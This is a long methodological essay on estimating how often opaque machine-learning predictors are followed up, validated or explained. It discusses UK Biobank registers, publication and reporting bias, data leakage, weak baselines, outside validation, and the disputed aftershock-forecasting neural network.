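- A summary describes what researchers intended, and they may do something else. Application 45925 in UK Biobank's records concerned risk factors for eye diseases, but its returned paper predicts biomarkers for the rest of the body from retinal photographs. A keyword search for predictive projects could miss it, so it would be safer to follow every project that uses retinal images.
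- Summaries may have become less informative. Conroy and colleagues explain that UK Biobank at first required a well-defined question and later accepted broader, exploratory projects. About a third of research groups were requesting the entire core data set.
- The search page describes its contents as "active" projects. If closed projects disappear from it, the register has a survivorship bias of its own. A counter should save a dated copy and check that old entries remain.
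- Links between projects and papers need checking. A page about application 43140 in UK Biobank's records carries the abstract of a study of 112 volunteers whose average age was 25.8. They can't have been UK Biobank participants, who were 40 to 69 when they joined.

The register also covers only work on UK Biobank data. Counting the predictors that hospitals and companies train on their own archives would require other registers or published articles.

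### Do researchers neglect unexplained predictors?

Comparing how often researchers follow up explained and unexplained predictors would be biased, because an opaque predictor normally becomes explained through a follow-up, so nearly every explained one has at least one. A fair test would classify models by what people knew about them at publication. It could compare opaque predictors with models from the same field and year whose features had already been named, and count the follow-ups to each group over the same number of years.

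The clinical studies give a rough baseline for ordinary models. Most regression models are not opaque in principle, because their formulas list the factors and weights, yet five in six of the articles that Arshi and colleagues followed had no external validation after publication. If 85% of opaque predictors also had no follow-up, that would suggest that researchers neglect opaque and ordinary models about equally, not that opacity puts them off. The comparison is imperfect because a follow-up of an opaque predictor can also be an attempt to explain it, which an ordinary formula does not need.

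Whether a model gets followed up may depend more on practical obstacles than on whether anyone understands it. Arshi and colleagues found that models presented in usable form, such as a formula or a scoring chart, were externally validated at about four times the rate of the others (hazard ratio 4.25, confidence interval 1.60 to 11.2). The number of patients in the original study made no clear difference. Only 37 of the 109 articles gave the full formula. This is an association in a small sample, and teams that present their models well may differ in other ways. Still, outsiders face the same obstacle when the makers of a neural network keep it private, as Dieck and colleagues complained about the Google network. Anyone counting these models should record whether the makers released each one before blaming its neglect on opacity.

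Researchers may also have attempted follow-ups without publishing results. Arshi and colleagues found four protocols (published plans) for validation, impact or feasibility studies among the publications that cited their 109 articles. None had led to a published result by the time of the search, though some of the studies may have been unfinished.

White, Parsons and colleagues (2024), in *Planned but ever published?*, studied planned work on a larger scale, using ClinicalTrials.gov, an American register of medical studies. They found 928 records of studies that planned to develop or validate a clinical prediction model. An estimated 12.3% had a matching publication within five years of starting, and 27.8% within ten. These figures do not separate abandoned projects from slow ones or from finished but unpublished ones. When the researchers downloaded the records, 35% of the studies were still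 recruiting participants and 27% were complete. They could also have missed papers that did not give the registration number correctly.

Even so, the figures indicate that a lack of published follow-up is weak evidence that nobody tried. Suppose each attempt to follow up a predictor has a 28% chance of being published. A predictor with one attempt would have a 72% chance of no published follow-up, and one with three independent attempts would have a 37% chance. Now suppose that half of 100 predictors had one attempt each and the other half had none. About 86 would have no published follow-up, and somebody would have tried to follow up 36 of those, or 42%. The real publication rate for opaque predictors may be quite different, since reanalysing existing photographs should take less time than recruiting patients.

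The UK Biobank register can help separate the two explanations because some of its projects announce a follow-up in advance. Application 43140, led from the University Medical Center Groningen, proposed to begin by validating recently published machine-learning results on UK Biobank data, and cited the Google paper as an example of what such methods can do. UK Biobank's *Predicting potential diseases from retinal images* describes a project that set out to improve on the Google group's predictions and to design a new measure computable from the images. Someone counting follow-ups could list all such projects, wait a fixed number of years, look for papers and returned results, and then ask the investigators whose projects had produced neither what happened.

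The answers would show which projects never started, which stopped midway and which finished without publishing, but they would be incomplete. Arshi and colleagues contacted up to five authors per article, with reminders, and received replies about only 31% of the articles. The list would also miss anyone who tried informally without registering a project.

### Citations as a measure of attention

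Papers that cite a predictor rarely follow up on it, so counting citations is a poor way to see which predictors get attention, though it would take much less work. Only 66 of the 5,821 publications that cited the models in Arshi and colleagues' sample (about 1%) validated one externally. A predictor could collect hundreds of citations from papers that mention it in their introductions without anyone testing it.

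Citations may also depend on results, as the title of Duyx and colleagues' 2017 systematic review, *Scientific citations favor positive results*, suggests. *Non-reporting of negative findings*, part of the Embassy of Good Science's online guide to research integrity, cites that review for the claim that positive results are more likely to be published. But being published and being cited are different outcomes, and a study can have one without the other. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy argued in 2021 that findings that fail to replicate are cited more than findings that do replicate, and other researchers replied to their argument.

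This research applies only indirectly to opaque predictors. Nearly every paper introducing a predictor reports that the model works, so a preference for positive results can't easily explain why one predictor attracts more attention than another. That preference could matter more among the follow-ups, where a paper that names a signal is a positive result and one that reports a failed search is a negative result. If later authors cite mainly the positive results, someone tracing references backwards from recent articles would tend to find the explanations and miss the failed searches. If Serra-Garcia and Gneezy are right, a list of the most-cited predictors might also contain too many that fail on new data. That would raise the share of failures in the tally, whereas a preference for positive follow-ups would raise the share of explanations.

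Researchers can reduce the first of these distortions by checking every publication that cites each predictor, however obscure. Arshi and colleagues did this, but earlier studies had found that citation searches in the two databases they used caught only 20% to 54% of relevant papers. To compensate, they searched both databases and checked references by hand. If they still missed half of the models that had been validated later, the true share of models with a later validation would be about 33%, not the 17% they found.

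## Results that never reach publication

Even a complete search of the literature finds only published attempts to explain a predictor. Suppose researchers try to explain 100 opaque predictors and succeed with 30. If 80% of the successes but only 20% of the failures are published, readers will see 24 successes and 14 failures. They will conclude that 63% of attempts succeed (24 of 38), although the true rate is 30%.

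This is the formula for the chain of filters with only two outcomes:

apparent success rate = *sp* ÷ (*sp* + (1 − *s*)*q*)

Here *s* is the true success rate, *p* is the chance that a success reaches publication and *q* is the chance that a failure does. (In the earlier version, *p* stood for a true share and *s* for the chance of staying visible.)

*p* and *q* affect the apparent success rate only through their ratio. This is easier to see with odds, the number of successes per failure. The apparent odds are the true odds multiplied by *p* ÷ *q*. In the example, the true odds are 30 to 70, or 0.43, and multiplying by 4 gives 1.71, which is 24 to 14. If *p* were 0.4 and *q* were 0.1, half as many papers would appear, but the apparent rate would still be 63%.

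### Running the formula backwards

Dividing the apparent odds by *p* ÷ *q* gives the true odds, so a reader who knew the ratio could correct the published rate. An apparent rate of 63% is compatible with very different true rates:

| *p* ÷ *q* | True success rate |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 77% |
| 1 | 63% |
| 2 | 46% |
| 4 | 30% |
| 10 | 15% |

The top row would apply if journals preferred a lasting mystery to an explanation. For attempts to explain models, *p* and *q* are unknown. They can't be taken from the publication rate that White and colleagues found for planned clinical prediction studies, because that rate combines successes and failures and concerns a different kind of work. Measuring *p* and *q* would require a list of attempts that includes unpublished ones and their results.

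The correction also needs at least one published failure. If readers see 24 successes and no failures, the apparent success rate is 100%, and the correction leaves it at 100% for any finite ratio. But if no failure ever reaches publication, any true success rate above zero would produce the same record.

### Failures that appear as successes

The formula assumes that readers can recognize a published failure, but a study may present a failure as a success. The best evidence of this comes from attempts to speed up fluid simulations. These simulations solve partial differential equations, which describe how quantities such as speed and pressure change across space and time. Standard numerical methods can be slow, so many researchers have trained neural networks to approximate the solutions faster.

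McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, tried to find every article up to April 2023 that used machine learning on a fluid-related equation and compared its speed with that of a standard method. They found 82. Researchers claimed to beat the standard method in 76 of them, reported doing worse in four, and reported similar or mixed results in two.

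They then checked whether the 76 comparisons were fair. A standard method runs faster if its user accepts a coarser answer, so a fair test has to compare the two methods at equal accuracy or equal running time. The standard method also has to be efficient for the equation being solved. Sixty of the 76 articles (79%) broke at least one of these rules and so used a weak baseline. Another two may have, and the remaining 14 seemed fair. The fair comparisons tended to show smaller improvements.

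McGreivy and Hakim re-ran ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines. The standard method won in seven, and the neural network kept a smaller advantage in the other three. One claimed speed-up of up to a thousandfold shrank to sevenfold. They mostly chose highly cited articles on simple problems, so seven in ten is not an estimate for all 76. They also wrote to the researchers behind every article and received 15 replies, of which seven agreed with their verdicts and six disagreed. They changed six of their 76 entries as a result.

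Taken at face value, 76 wins and four losses are a success rate of 95%. For selective publication alone to produce that record from a true rate of 50%, wins would have to be 19 times as likely as losses to be published. But if fair comparisons turned 40 of the 76 wins into losses, the published articles alone would contain 36 wins and 44 losses.

McGreivy and Hakim also looked for signs that researchers leave out unfavourable results. Of 232 abstracts in the field that mentioned good or bad results, 220 mentioned only good ones, 12 mentioned both and none mentioned only bad ones. Some articles gave the running time for some equations but not others. Three articles compared the network with a stronger baseline in the main text but a weaker one in the abstract.

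The most direct test used articles on physics-informed neural networks, which researchers train to satisfy the equation being solved. Specialists know that these networks are slower than standard methods on this kind of problem. Of 60 such articles, five (8%) mentioned relative speed in the abstract and seven (12%) mentioned it anywhere. Of the 76 articles that claimed to outperform a standard method, 61 (80%) mentioned relative speed in the abstract.

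That contrast arises partly from how the two groups were formed, because an article had to compare speeds to join the 76 but not to join the 60. Of the seven articles in the second group that did compare speeds, five did so in the abstract, which is close to the 80%. Researchers may also have seen no point in reporting a weakness that their colleagues already knew about. Even so, all 60 teams had used a standard method to check their network's accuracy, so they must have known roughly how long that method took. A newcomer reading their articles would seldom learn that the network was slower. McGreivy and Hakim describe their findings as evidence of reporting bias rather than proof of it.

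Researchers who explain an opaque predictor can test many features and report only those that worked. They can also measure their explanation against a poorly trained copy of the model, which makes the explanation appear to recover a larger share of the model's performance.

### Accuracy that falls as studies grow

When many teams have worked on the same prediction, the pattern of their scores can reveal that results are missing. Accuracy should rise with sample size and then level off, because a model trained on more data should do at least as well. But Saidi, Dasarathy and Berisha (2024), in *Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science*, show that larger studies tend to report lower accuracy for published models that detect Alzheimer's disease or schizophrenia from brain scans.

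They attribute this to overfitting and publication bias. Overfitting here means that a team tries many versions of a model and keeps the one that scores best on the test cases, so that chance features of those cases inflate the score. Publication bias arises because scores from small studies vary a lot by luck, and teams publish the high ones. Both effects shrink as samples grow. Saidi and colleagues describe the accuracy that a team obtains with *n* participants as follows:

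accuracy obtained = *A* + *αn*^*β* + *ζ*/√*n* + noise

*A* is the accuracy that models would approach with unlimited data. The second term is the shortfall from limited data. It lowers accuracy and shrinks as *n* grows, because *α* and *β* are both negative. The term *ζ*/√*n* is the boost from overfitting. The noise averages zero and has a standard deviation of *c*/√*n*. A team publishes only if its accuracy exceeds a threshold, which falls as *n* grows because researchers are more inclined to publish large studies.

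One of their simulations uses *A* = 0.78, *α* = −1.24, *β* = −0.76, *ζ* = 0.45 and *c* = 0.50. Suppose the publication threshold is 80% for a study of 100 participants and 75% for one of 1,000. The formula then gives these averages:

| | 100 participants | 1,000 participants |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 74.3% | 77.3% |
| With overfitting | 78.8% | 78.8% |
| With overfitting, published studies only | 83.6% | 78.8% |

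True accuracy rises by three points between the two sample sizes, while published accuracy falls by almost five.

Overfitting raises all the scores at a given sample size by the same amount, so their spread doesn't change. A publication threshold removes the low scores, which raises the average and narrows the spread. In the example with 100 participants, the standard deviation falls from 5 points to about 2.8. Saidi and colleagues look for the values of *A*, *α*, *β*, *ζ* and *c* that best reproduce both the average and the spread of the published scores at each sample size. They don't know the threshold, so they estimate it from the lowest published score at neighbouring sample sizes. The method is a form of truncated regression, which fits a curve to data that lacks values below a cutoff. Removing the overfitting and publication terms then leaves the corrected learning curve.

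Overfitting is hard to separate from the shortfall with this method when *β* is close to −0.5, because both terms then change with 1/√*n* and the scores give only their sum. The estimate of *A* can still be sound.

In one test, Saidi and colleagues simulated 20 teams that chose their features using all the data before setting aside test cases, which is a kind of leakage. They kept only the accuracies above a threshold hidden from the correction method, which still recovered a curve close to the true one. They also applied the method to published studies of brain scans and compared the estimated limit, *A*, with the accuracy of a later large study:

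| Condition | Estimated limit (95% confidence interval) | Accuracy in large study | Sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 88% (84% to 96%) | 91% | 85,721 |
| Schizophrenia | 73% (70% to 81%) | 80% | 1,100 |
| Autism | 87% (80% to 93%) | 75% | 1,026 |

Two of the three large studies fall within the interval. For autism, Saidi and colleagues suggest that the large study's model could be improved. The correction may also have removed too little bias, and three comparisons with intervals this wide can't show which explanation is right. The method also has no term for differences between patients. Large studies often combine data from several hospitals, and the variety of patients and scanners may make the task harder, so accuracy could fall as studies get larger even if every team published all its results.

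The correction needs many studies of the same task, and most opaque predictors have only one. Predicting sex from retinal photographs has been studied in a handful of papers. The Google group used far more photographs than Berk and colleagues and also got a higher AUC. That is no sign of the pattern in the brain-scan studies, where smaller samples went with higher accuracy, but there are too few papers to rule it out.

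### Evidence from funnel plots

Some reviews of medical AI find little sign of missing studies. They usually check with a funnel plot, which shows each study as a dot, with its result on the horizontal axis and its precision on the vertical axis, so large studies are near the top. The results of small studies vary more by chance, so if nothing is missing, the dots should form a symmetrical upside-down funnel. If small studies with poor results stayed unpublished, one of the lower corners will be empty. Egger's test checks whether small studies give systematically different results from large ones. The trim-and-fill method adds imaginary studies to balance the plot and recalculates the average.

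Chen, Chan and Chan (2026), in *Clinical setting-dependent diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence and store-and-forward diabetic retinopathy screening*, pooled 28 studies in which software or remote human graders examined retinal photographs for damage caused by diabetes. For each of four grades or types of damage, they assessed sensitivity, the share of affected people the test flags, and specificity, the share of unaffected people it clears. Plots used to check for missing studies showed mild signs of them for specificity in detecting damage serious enough to need referral and damage that threatens sight. The other six plots showed no meaningful sign. Adjusting for missing studies with trim-and-fill lowered the pooled specificity for referable damage by no more than about 3%.

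Wu and Li (2026), in *Effectiveness of screening modalities for early detection of diabetic retinopathy*, also report no evidence of publication bias for standalone AI tools, but that group had only six studies, too few to show much about a plot's shape. They found some signs of publication bias among five studies of community screening.

These results do not necessarily conflict with those of Saidi and colleagues. In the review by Chen, Chan and Chan, large studies testing existing systems received most of the weight. A team that has screened thousands of patients to test a system probably has reason to publish whatever it finds. The brain-scan studies mostly tried to build new models, often from small samples, and a team can easily drop such an attempt without telling anyone. Most opaque predictors are also new models.

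A symmetrical plot can also hide missing studies. If screening systems differ greatly in quality and companies shelve the poor ones whether they tested them on 200 patients or 20,000, dots will be missing at every height, and the rest may look balanced around an average that is too high. The plot also keeps its shape if all the studies exaggerate their results by about the same amount. An uneven plot can have causes other than bias, such as small studies enrolling sicker patients whose disease is easier to detect.

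There is also little reason to assume that the missing studies are the small ones. Leeflang, Deeks and colleagues (2013), in *Cochrane diagnostic test accuracy reviews*, point out that a study of a test's accuracy usually has no p-value (the standard measure of statistical significance), which can influence publication in other fields. They add that little is known about what drives publication in diagnostic research. When they wrote, there was no formal register of these studies, and researchers could do one without planning it in advance, using data they already had. All of this applies to a team that trains a network on an existing set of photographs.

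A funnel plot also covers only one question, and only if several teams have published on it. If ten teams tried to predict some blood value from retinal photographs and all failed and published nothing, there is no plot to examine. There is also none if only one team succeeded and published. The surprising predictions that readers hear about may be the successes among hundreds of tasks that researchers tried, and a symmetrical plot for each success would give no information about the other tasks.

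### Should researchers have to publish their failures?

If missing failures distort the record, one remedy is to publish more of them, which Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024) advocate in *Position: Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning*. They call a result negative when a method does not predict significantly better than existing ones on relevant problems. They think papers showing that an established method performs worse than expected already have a better chance of publication than papers on new methods that fail to beat the best available.

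They argue that unpublished failures waste money and computing time because other teams repeat them, and that published ones can lead to progress. In 1994, for example, Bengio and colleagues described why a type of network for sequences was hard to train, which led to a design that reduced the problem. They propose conference tracks for negative results, funding for replication, and a section on failed attempts in papers by competition winners. They also suggest a two-stage review in which referees first judge the idea and planned experiments without seeing the results.

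One objection to publishing negative results is that a failure may only reflect bad tuning or a programming error. Karl and colleagues answer that a small success can equally come from lucky settings or carefully chosen datasets, and that referees should check the experiments in both cases. Another objection is that journals would publish only the fashionable negative results. Karl and colleagues reply that journals already do this with positive results and that publishing more negative ones would not make it worse.

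That answer may satisfy someone who wants more useful papers, but it is less help in estimating a base rate. Karl and colleagues recommend judging failed new methods partly by how surprising the failure is, and see little point in publishing an obvious one. Under that rule, published failures would still differ from unpublished ones, so someone counting them could not treat them as a random sample. The two-stage review is better for counting because the first decision cannot depend on the result. McGreivy and Hakim recommend a similar scheme.

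Heesen and Bright (2025), in *Publication bias is bad for science if not necessarily scientists*, ask whether such policies are needed. They start with assumptions that favour the sceptic, imagining a scientist who knows exactly which results reach publication. Suppose she is estimating the size of an effect and knows that journals print only results far enough from zero. She can calculate how likely each printed result was given that filter, and her estimate will converge on the truth as more studies appear. A reader who ignores the filter will settle on a value too far from zero. The scientist doesn't need to know the filter in advance if she is open-minded about it, because she can learn about it from the sizes of the published effects.

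Heesen and Bright then prove that a reader may sometimes prefer the biased literature, because each study takes time to read. If she only needs to know whether an effect is positive or negative, one extreme result nearly settles it, so with a strict enough filter, the extra studies in an unfiltered literature are not worth her time. Heesen and Bright admit that this case is somewhat contrived. When they simulated a scientist who wants to estimate the size of the effect, publishing everything was usually better if reading times were realistic, and readers who ignored the filter benefited most.

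Heesen and Bright argue that society benefits from research largely through what they call go-betweens, such as journalists, civil servants and consultants, who use results from fields they do not work in and rarely know how those results were selected for publication. They conclude that this makes a case for requiring scientists to accept the burden of a policy such as compulsory registration of studies. They leave open whether the benefits of any particular policy outweigh its burdens, and warn of side effects. For example, if well-known researchers could more easily get a promise of publication in advance, the policy could make it harder for junior researchers to win grants.

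Someone who cites famous explained predictors as evidence that people can understand what models learn is in much the same position as a go-between. Specialists may be no better off, because the argument about the well-informed scientist depends on results that have a size. When a filter removes part of the range of sizes, the missing part can show in the results that remain, and Saidi and colleagues use the same kind of evidence in their correction. An outcome recorded only as "explained" or "not explained" has no such range. Readers see two counts, and every combination in the earlier table fits them equally well.

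### Failed attempts to explain a model

The studies of fluid simulations, brain scans and retinopathy screening all measure bias in claims about performance, but none measures how often researchers try to explain a model, fail and publish nothing. Karl and colleagues' definition of a negative result also concerns predictive performance, so it would not cover a failed search for the signal a predictor uses.

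Publication bias could be weaker or stronger for attempts to explain predictors than for measurements of their performance. A team that fails to explain a famous predictor may still be able to publish, because the mystery interests readers. But a failed search is hard to make convincing. A speed comparison produces a number, while a team that has tested 12 features cannot rule out that a thirteenth matters, so referees may see the work as unfinished. Researchers may also wait for a better idea and never return to the project.

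Researchers therefore have to look directly for evidence of failed explanations, and it may not exist. Some could be in doctoral theses, workshop papers, limitations paragraphs, or the appendices of papers on other subjects. Dieck and colleagues' letter shows that a rejected hypothesis sometimes appears in print. Other attempts may be remembered only by the people who made them, so anyone counting failed attempts would have to ask the teams that had the data and skills to try.

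## Checking that a predictor holds up before asking what it uses

An attempt to explain a predictor can also fail because a mistake in the analysis produced its score and there is no signal to find. If a coder recorded such a case as "No, despite a search", the mistake would count as evidence that explanation is hard, so it makes sense to check the predictor's performance first.

Four checks cover most of what can go wrong: looking for leakage, comparing the model with a simple baseline, training it again, and testing it on outside data. The first three need only the original data and code. Leakage comes first because an unnoticed leak can also raise the baseline's score and will still be there after retraining.

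### Looking for leakage

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected 22 reviews from 17 fields in which researchers had documented errors in machine-learning papers. All 22 reported leakage, and together they listed 294 affected papers. Kapoor and Narayanan sort leakage into eight types:

| Type | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
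| No test set | Researchers score the model on the data they trained it on |
| Joint preparation | They fill gaps or rebalance the classes using all the data, and only then split it |
| Joint feature selection | They use the test cases as well when choosing the most useful features |
| Duplicates | The same record is in both the training set and the test set |
| Illegitimate features | The model sees a stand-in for the answer, such as a patient's blood-pressure drugs when it is predicting high blood pressure |
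| Wrong order in time | A model meant to predict the future trains on data from after the test period |
| Related cases | Training and test data come from the same people, or from other linked units |
| Unrepresentative test set | Researchers leave out hard cases, or test in one place and make claims about others |

The last type overlaps with what earlier sections call an artifact. Kapoor and Narayanan's examples include networks trained to detect pneumonia on one hospital's X-rays, which did not work on another's because the hospitals produced their images slightly differently. To tell leakage from an artifact, a coder can ask whether a correct analysis of the same data would give the same score. Duplicated patients are leakage because they stop raising the score once researchers split the data properly, whereas a difference between scanners is an artifact because it can keep raising the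 score however the data are split.

If correcting a leak lowers the AUC to about 0.5, the coder should answer "No" to the question of whether performance holds on new data. If the AUC falls only part of the way, the predictor stays in the count with its new score, and the share of its performance that the named signals recover has to be recalculated. For example, if a model scores 0.90 and the named signals score 0.70, the signals recover half of the model's performance above chance. If correcting a leak lowers the model's score to 0.75 and the signals still score 0.70, they recover 0.20 out of 0.25, or 80%. With a cutoff of 80%, the case would move from "Partly" to "Yes".

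The number of affected papers depends on what the compilers include. An earlier version, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022), counted 329 papers from 20 reviews, while the published version counted 35 fewer papers from more reviews. Kapoor and Narayanan describe the published figure as a lower bound. Fields use different words for the same errors, which makes a systematic search difficult, and most reviewers read the papers but not the code.

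Neither total is a rate, but the earlier version gives the number of papers examined for 11 of its 20 reviews. Together, those 11 reviews found problems in 297 of 487 papers, or 61%. The share ranged from 19% in a review of software engineering to 100% in reviews of satellite imaging, radiology and computer security. The other nine reviews contributed 32 papers, and five of them covered only one paper each. The 61% is a poor guide to machine-learning papers in general, because people tend to review a field's errors when they already suspect many. Some of the problems may not be leakage.

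Kapoor and Narayanan then reanalysed political science studies that predict civil wars from factors such as national income and poverty. Several had reported that complex models, such as random forests (which combine many decision trees), far outperformed logistic regression, a much older and simpler method. Their search found 124 papers, of which 12 predicted civil war, kept separate test data and shared all their code and data. Four of the 12 contained errors, and those four were the only ones that claimed an advantage for complex models.

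Kapoor and Narayanan found errors in four papers that compared complex models with logistic regression. In one, the researchers had filled gaps in the training and test data together. Two others misused a dataset whose gaps had already been filled, and the fourth used stand-ins for the outcome as features. After correction, the complex models did no better than logistic regression in three of the papers, and in the remaining one their lead in AUC shrank from 0.14 to 0.01. All four papers had appeared in leading journals, and Kapoor and Narayanan note that nobody could have caught the errors just by reading the papers.

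Four of the 12 papers had errors, and they were the only four with a striking result. With so few papers, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate among striking results extends down to about 40%. The pattern is still a concern because opaque predictors attract attention by being surprising. A coder who can't get a predictor's data and code can rarely rule out leakage.

### Comparing the model with a simple baseline

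A simple baseline is a model with few parameters, usually built on features that people already measure. If it predicts as well as the network, the network's score may still be sound, but the score is no longer evidence that the network found something people had missed. The signal may be one that people have already named.

The new answer depends on what the baseline uses. Suppose a network predicts kidney disease from retinal photographs with an AUC of 0.75, and a model using only the patient's age reaches 0.74. The network may be estimating age from the photograph. If someone shows that the two models agree case by case, the coder can enter "Yes, a known feature". If a model using only the name of the clinic reaches 0.74, the likely answer is "Yes, an artifact". If the baseline is only a smaller network trained on the same photographs, the comparison doesn't identify what the original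 network uses, so the code stays the same.

Comparing a predictor with a baseline is useful only if the baseline is the best one available. Poor baselines made neural networks look faster than they were at solving fluid equations, and a similar problem arises in aftershock forecasting.

### Training the model again

A network's score depends partly on chance, because it varies with the random parameter values at the start of training and the choice of test cases. Researchers can vary both and train again. If the published AUC was 0.81 and ten repeats gave AUCs from 0.52 to 0.81, the median would be a fairer score than the best run. If the repeats come close to 0.5, the coder should answer "Cannot tell".

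Chance matters most when the test set contains few positive cases. In one of the 12 civil-war papers, Blair and Sambanis tested their model on data with only 11 outbreaks of war and reported an AUC of 0.85. When Kapoor and Narayanan resampled the test data, they got a 95% confidence interval of 0.66 to 0.95, and the model was not significantly better than any of the four others it was compared with. Nine of the 12 papers gave no significance test or measure of uncertainty for comparisons between models.

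### Testing on outside data

Much of the evidence about outside tests comes from radiology. Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022) compared the performance of 86 radiology algorithms on internal and outside data. On the outside data, 81% did worse and 24% lost at least 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. Kelly, Judge and colleagues (2022, *Radiology artificial intelligence*) reviewed 535 studies of deep learning from 2015 to 2019. Of these, 169 used external validation, and 77 allowed a direct comparison with internal performance. Performance in those 77 studies fell by 6% on average, ranging from a 4% improvement to a 44% fall, and the fall was 10% or less in 60 of them.

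In both reviews, most models lost a little performance and a minority lost a lot. But it is hard to say what a 6% fall would mean for an opaque predictor, because only 27 of the 535 studies were aimed mainly at prediction, and predicting something radiologists can't see is a different task from outlining a tumour they can see. The most common main measure was the Dice score, which compares the area a model outlines with the area an expert outlines. AUC was the main measure in 29% of the studies.

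The models with published outside tests are also a selected group. The 77 studies make up 14% of those reviewed, and Kelly and colleagues suspect publication bias because so many did well both internally and externally. Suppose, for example, that 50 models lose 0.02 of AUC on outside data and another 50 lose 0.20, an average loss of 0.11. If teams publish the outside test for 90% of the first group and 30% of the second, readers will see 45 small losses and 15 large ones, averaging 0.065. Outsiders who test someone else's model have less reason to withhold a poor result, so the coder should record who ran each test.

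A drop in AUC also doesn't mean that there is no signal. The part of the above-chance performance that survives is

retained share = (outside AUC − 0.5) ÷ (internal AUC − 0.5)

A model that falls from 0.90 to 0.80 keeps 75% of its above-chance performance and still needs an explanation. One that falls from 0.65 to 0.55 also loses 0.10 but keeps only a third, so there may be little left to explain. The cause of the fall also matters. It could be a different camera, an artifact present only in the original hospital's images, or, as at Moorfields Eye Hospital, disease in the new patients.

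A coder could therefore answer "Yes" when the AUC in the outside test is clearly above 0.5, and enter the retained share next to it. "No" should mean that a reasonably large outside test found performance close to chance. An AUC of 0.55 from 25 patients with a disease and 25 without it has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.39 to 0.71, so the right answer in that case is "Cannot tell".

### The aftershock network, date by date

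One widely publicised case, about predicting aftershocks, went through several of these checks in public. After a large earthquake (the mainshock), seismologists can forecast fairly well how quickly the aftershocks will die away, but it is harder to predict where they will occur. The most widely used guide to their location is the change in Coulomb failure stress, which measures how far the mainshock has pushed nearby faults towards slipping or clamped them shut.

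In *Deep learning of aftershock patterns following large earthquakes*, DeVries, Viégas and colleagues (2018) used 199 models of how the rock slipped in 118 mainshocks. They divided the ground around each mainshock into cubes 5 km on a side and trained a neural network to predict whether a cube contained an aftershock within a year. The network's 12 inputs were the absolute values of the six components of the stress change at the cube's centre, and their negatives. It had six hidden layers and 13,451 parameters. The team trained it on about three-quarters of the mainshocks and tested it on the rest, where it had an AUC of 0.849, compared with 0.583 for Coulomb stress.

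Aftershocks are rare in any given cube, so even the better forecast was wrong about most of the cubes it marked as likely to have one. Only 6% of the cubes marked by the network had an aftershock, compared with 3% for Coulomb stress.

The same paper also contained an explanation of the network's predictions. Two established measures, the maximum change in shear stress and the von Mises yield criterion, each had an AUC of about 0.847 on the same test data. By these figures, either measure achieves 99% of the network's improvement over chance (0.347 of 0.349), while Coulomb stress achieves 24%. DeVries and colleagues also reported that each of these two measures, and a third, the sum of the absolute values of the six stress components, explained more than 98% of the variance in the network's output. That figure comes from idealised faults, so it shows that the maps look alike in a simple case,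 but not that the network and the measures make the same errors on the real earthquakes in the test data.

DeVries and colleagues checked how much the result depended on their choices. They trained 20 more networks on reduced versions of the data, and the lowest AUC was 0.78. The networks beat the two established measures in 18 of the 20 comparisons. This may reflect a small real advantage, but the versions reuse the same earthquakes, so they are not 20 independent tests. When the team limited the depth of the cubes in the full data, the network scored 0.833 and the two measures 0.838.

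In April 2019, Mignan and Broccardo's *One neuron is more informative than a deep neural network* reproduced the network's AUC of 0.85, then matched it with a single artificial neuron, a logistic regression with two parameters and one stress measure as input. The paper pointed out that several members of the team that built the network had already reached about 0.85 with simple stress measures in *What Is Better Than Coulomb Failure Stress?* (Meade, DeVries and colleagues, 2017). The network's advantage, 0.849 against 0.583, was therefore over a weak baseline.

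Mignan and Broccardo also tried a model that uses no stress calculations. Its only inputs are the distance *r* from the cube to the rupture and the average slip *d* of the mainshock, both in metres:

probability of an aftershock = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(10.18 − 2.32 log₁₀ *r* + 1.16 log₁₀ *d*))

The model's AUC was 0.86. It gives a probability of 0.5 at a distance from the rupture of about 24 km times the square root of *d*, the average slip in metres, so it flags every cube within 24 km after a slip of 1 m and within 49 km after a slip of 4 m. These probabilities are far too high to take literally, because the training data contained equal numbers of cubes with and without aftershocks. In the test data, only 5.4% of the flagged cubes had an aftershock.

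Stress changes fade with distance from the rupture, so a network that sees only stress could be using it as a stand-in for distance. DeVries and colleagues included distance among the 40 measures they compared with the network on idealised faults, and it was not one of the three that fitted best. Mignan (2019), in *Forecasting aftershocks*, explains why a simple rule could do so well. Each cube was a separate case described by 12 numbers, so a deep network had no spatial pattern to learn.

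In June 2019, the data scientist Rajiv Shah raised a more serious objection in *Stand Up for Best Practices*. He accused DeVries and colleagues of leakage, mainly because the network's AUC was much higher on the test data than on the training data. His code repository, *Issues with Deep Learning of Aftershocks by DeVries*, also describes getting similar scores after training on only 1,500 of the 4.7 million rows, and mentions a potential leak in how the team split the data. He had already taken his concerns to *Nature*, which published the original paper. The journal told him in January 2019 that it saw no need for a correction, because the team mainly wanted insight into nature and was less concerned with details of the algorithm.

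A higher score on test data than on training data is unusual but does not prove leakage. In the original paper, the network's AUC was 0.765 for the 1999 Chi-Chi earthquake in Taiwan and 0.956 for the 1995 Kobe earthquake, so one set of earthquakes can easily be harder than another. DeVries and colleagues also kept each mainshock entirely in the training data or the test data. This prevents the most obvious leak, but two large earthquakes close together in place and time could still share aftershocks.

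The single neuron's score is the best evidence against a serious leak of this kind. A model with two parameters can't memorise individual cubes, so if the network had gained much from memorising them, it should have scored higher than the neuron on the same test data, and it didn't. The comparison can't rule out a flaw that helped both models equally.

In October 2019, *Nature* published the single-neuron result as *One neuron versus deep learning in aftershock prediction* (Mignan and Broccardo, 2019), along with a reply by Brendan Meade, one of the original team (*Reply to*, 2019). The news site Synced quotes from the exchanges in *Harvard & Google Seismic Paper Hit With Rebuttals*. DeVries and Meade had earlier answered Shah by questioning his knowledge of earthquakes. Meade now wrote that the close match with a simpler model was "a core result of our paper".

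He had a point, since the 2018 paper reported that match. But its abstract also credited machine learning with better forecasts, although the team had made equally good ones without a neural network the year before. Readers seem to have taken away the message about deep learning. *Nature*'s own news headline in 2018 was "Artificial intelligence nails predictions of earthquake aftershocks". Mignan and Broccardo complain in *Neural Network Applications in Earthquake Prediction (1994-2019)* (2019) that recent literature described the 13,451-parameter network as "compact".

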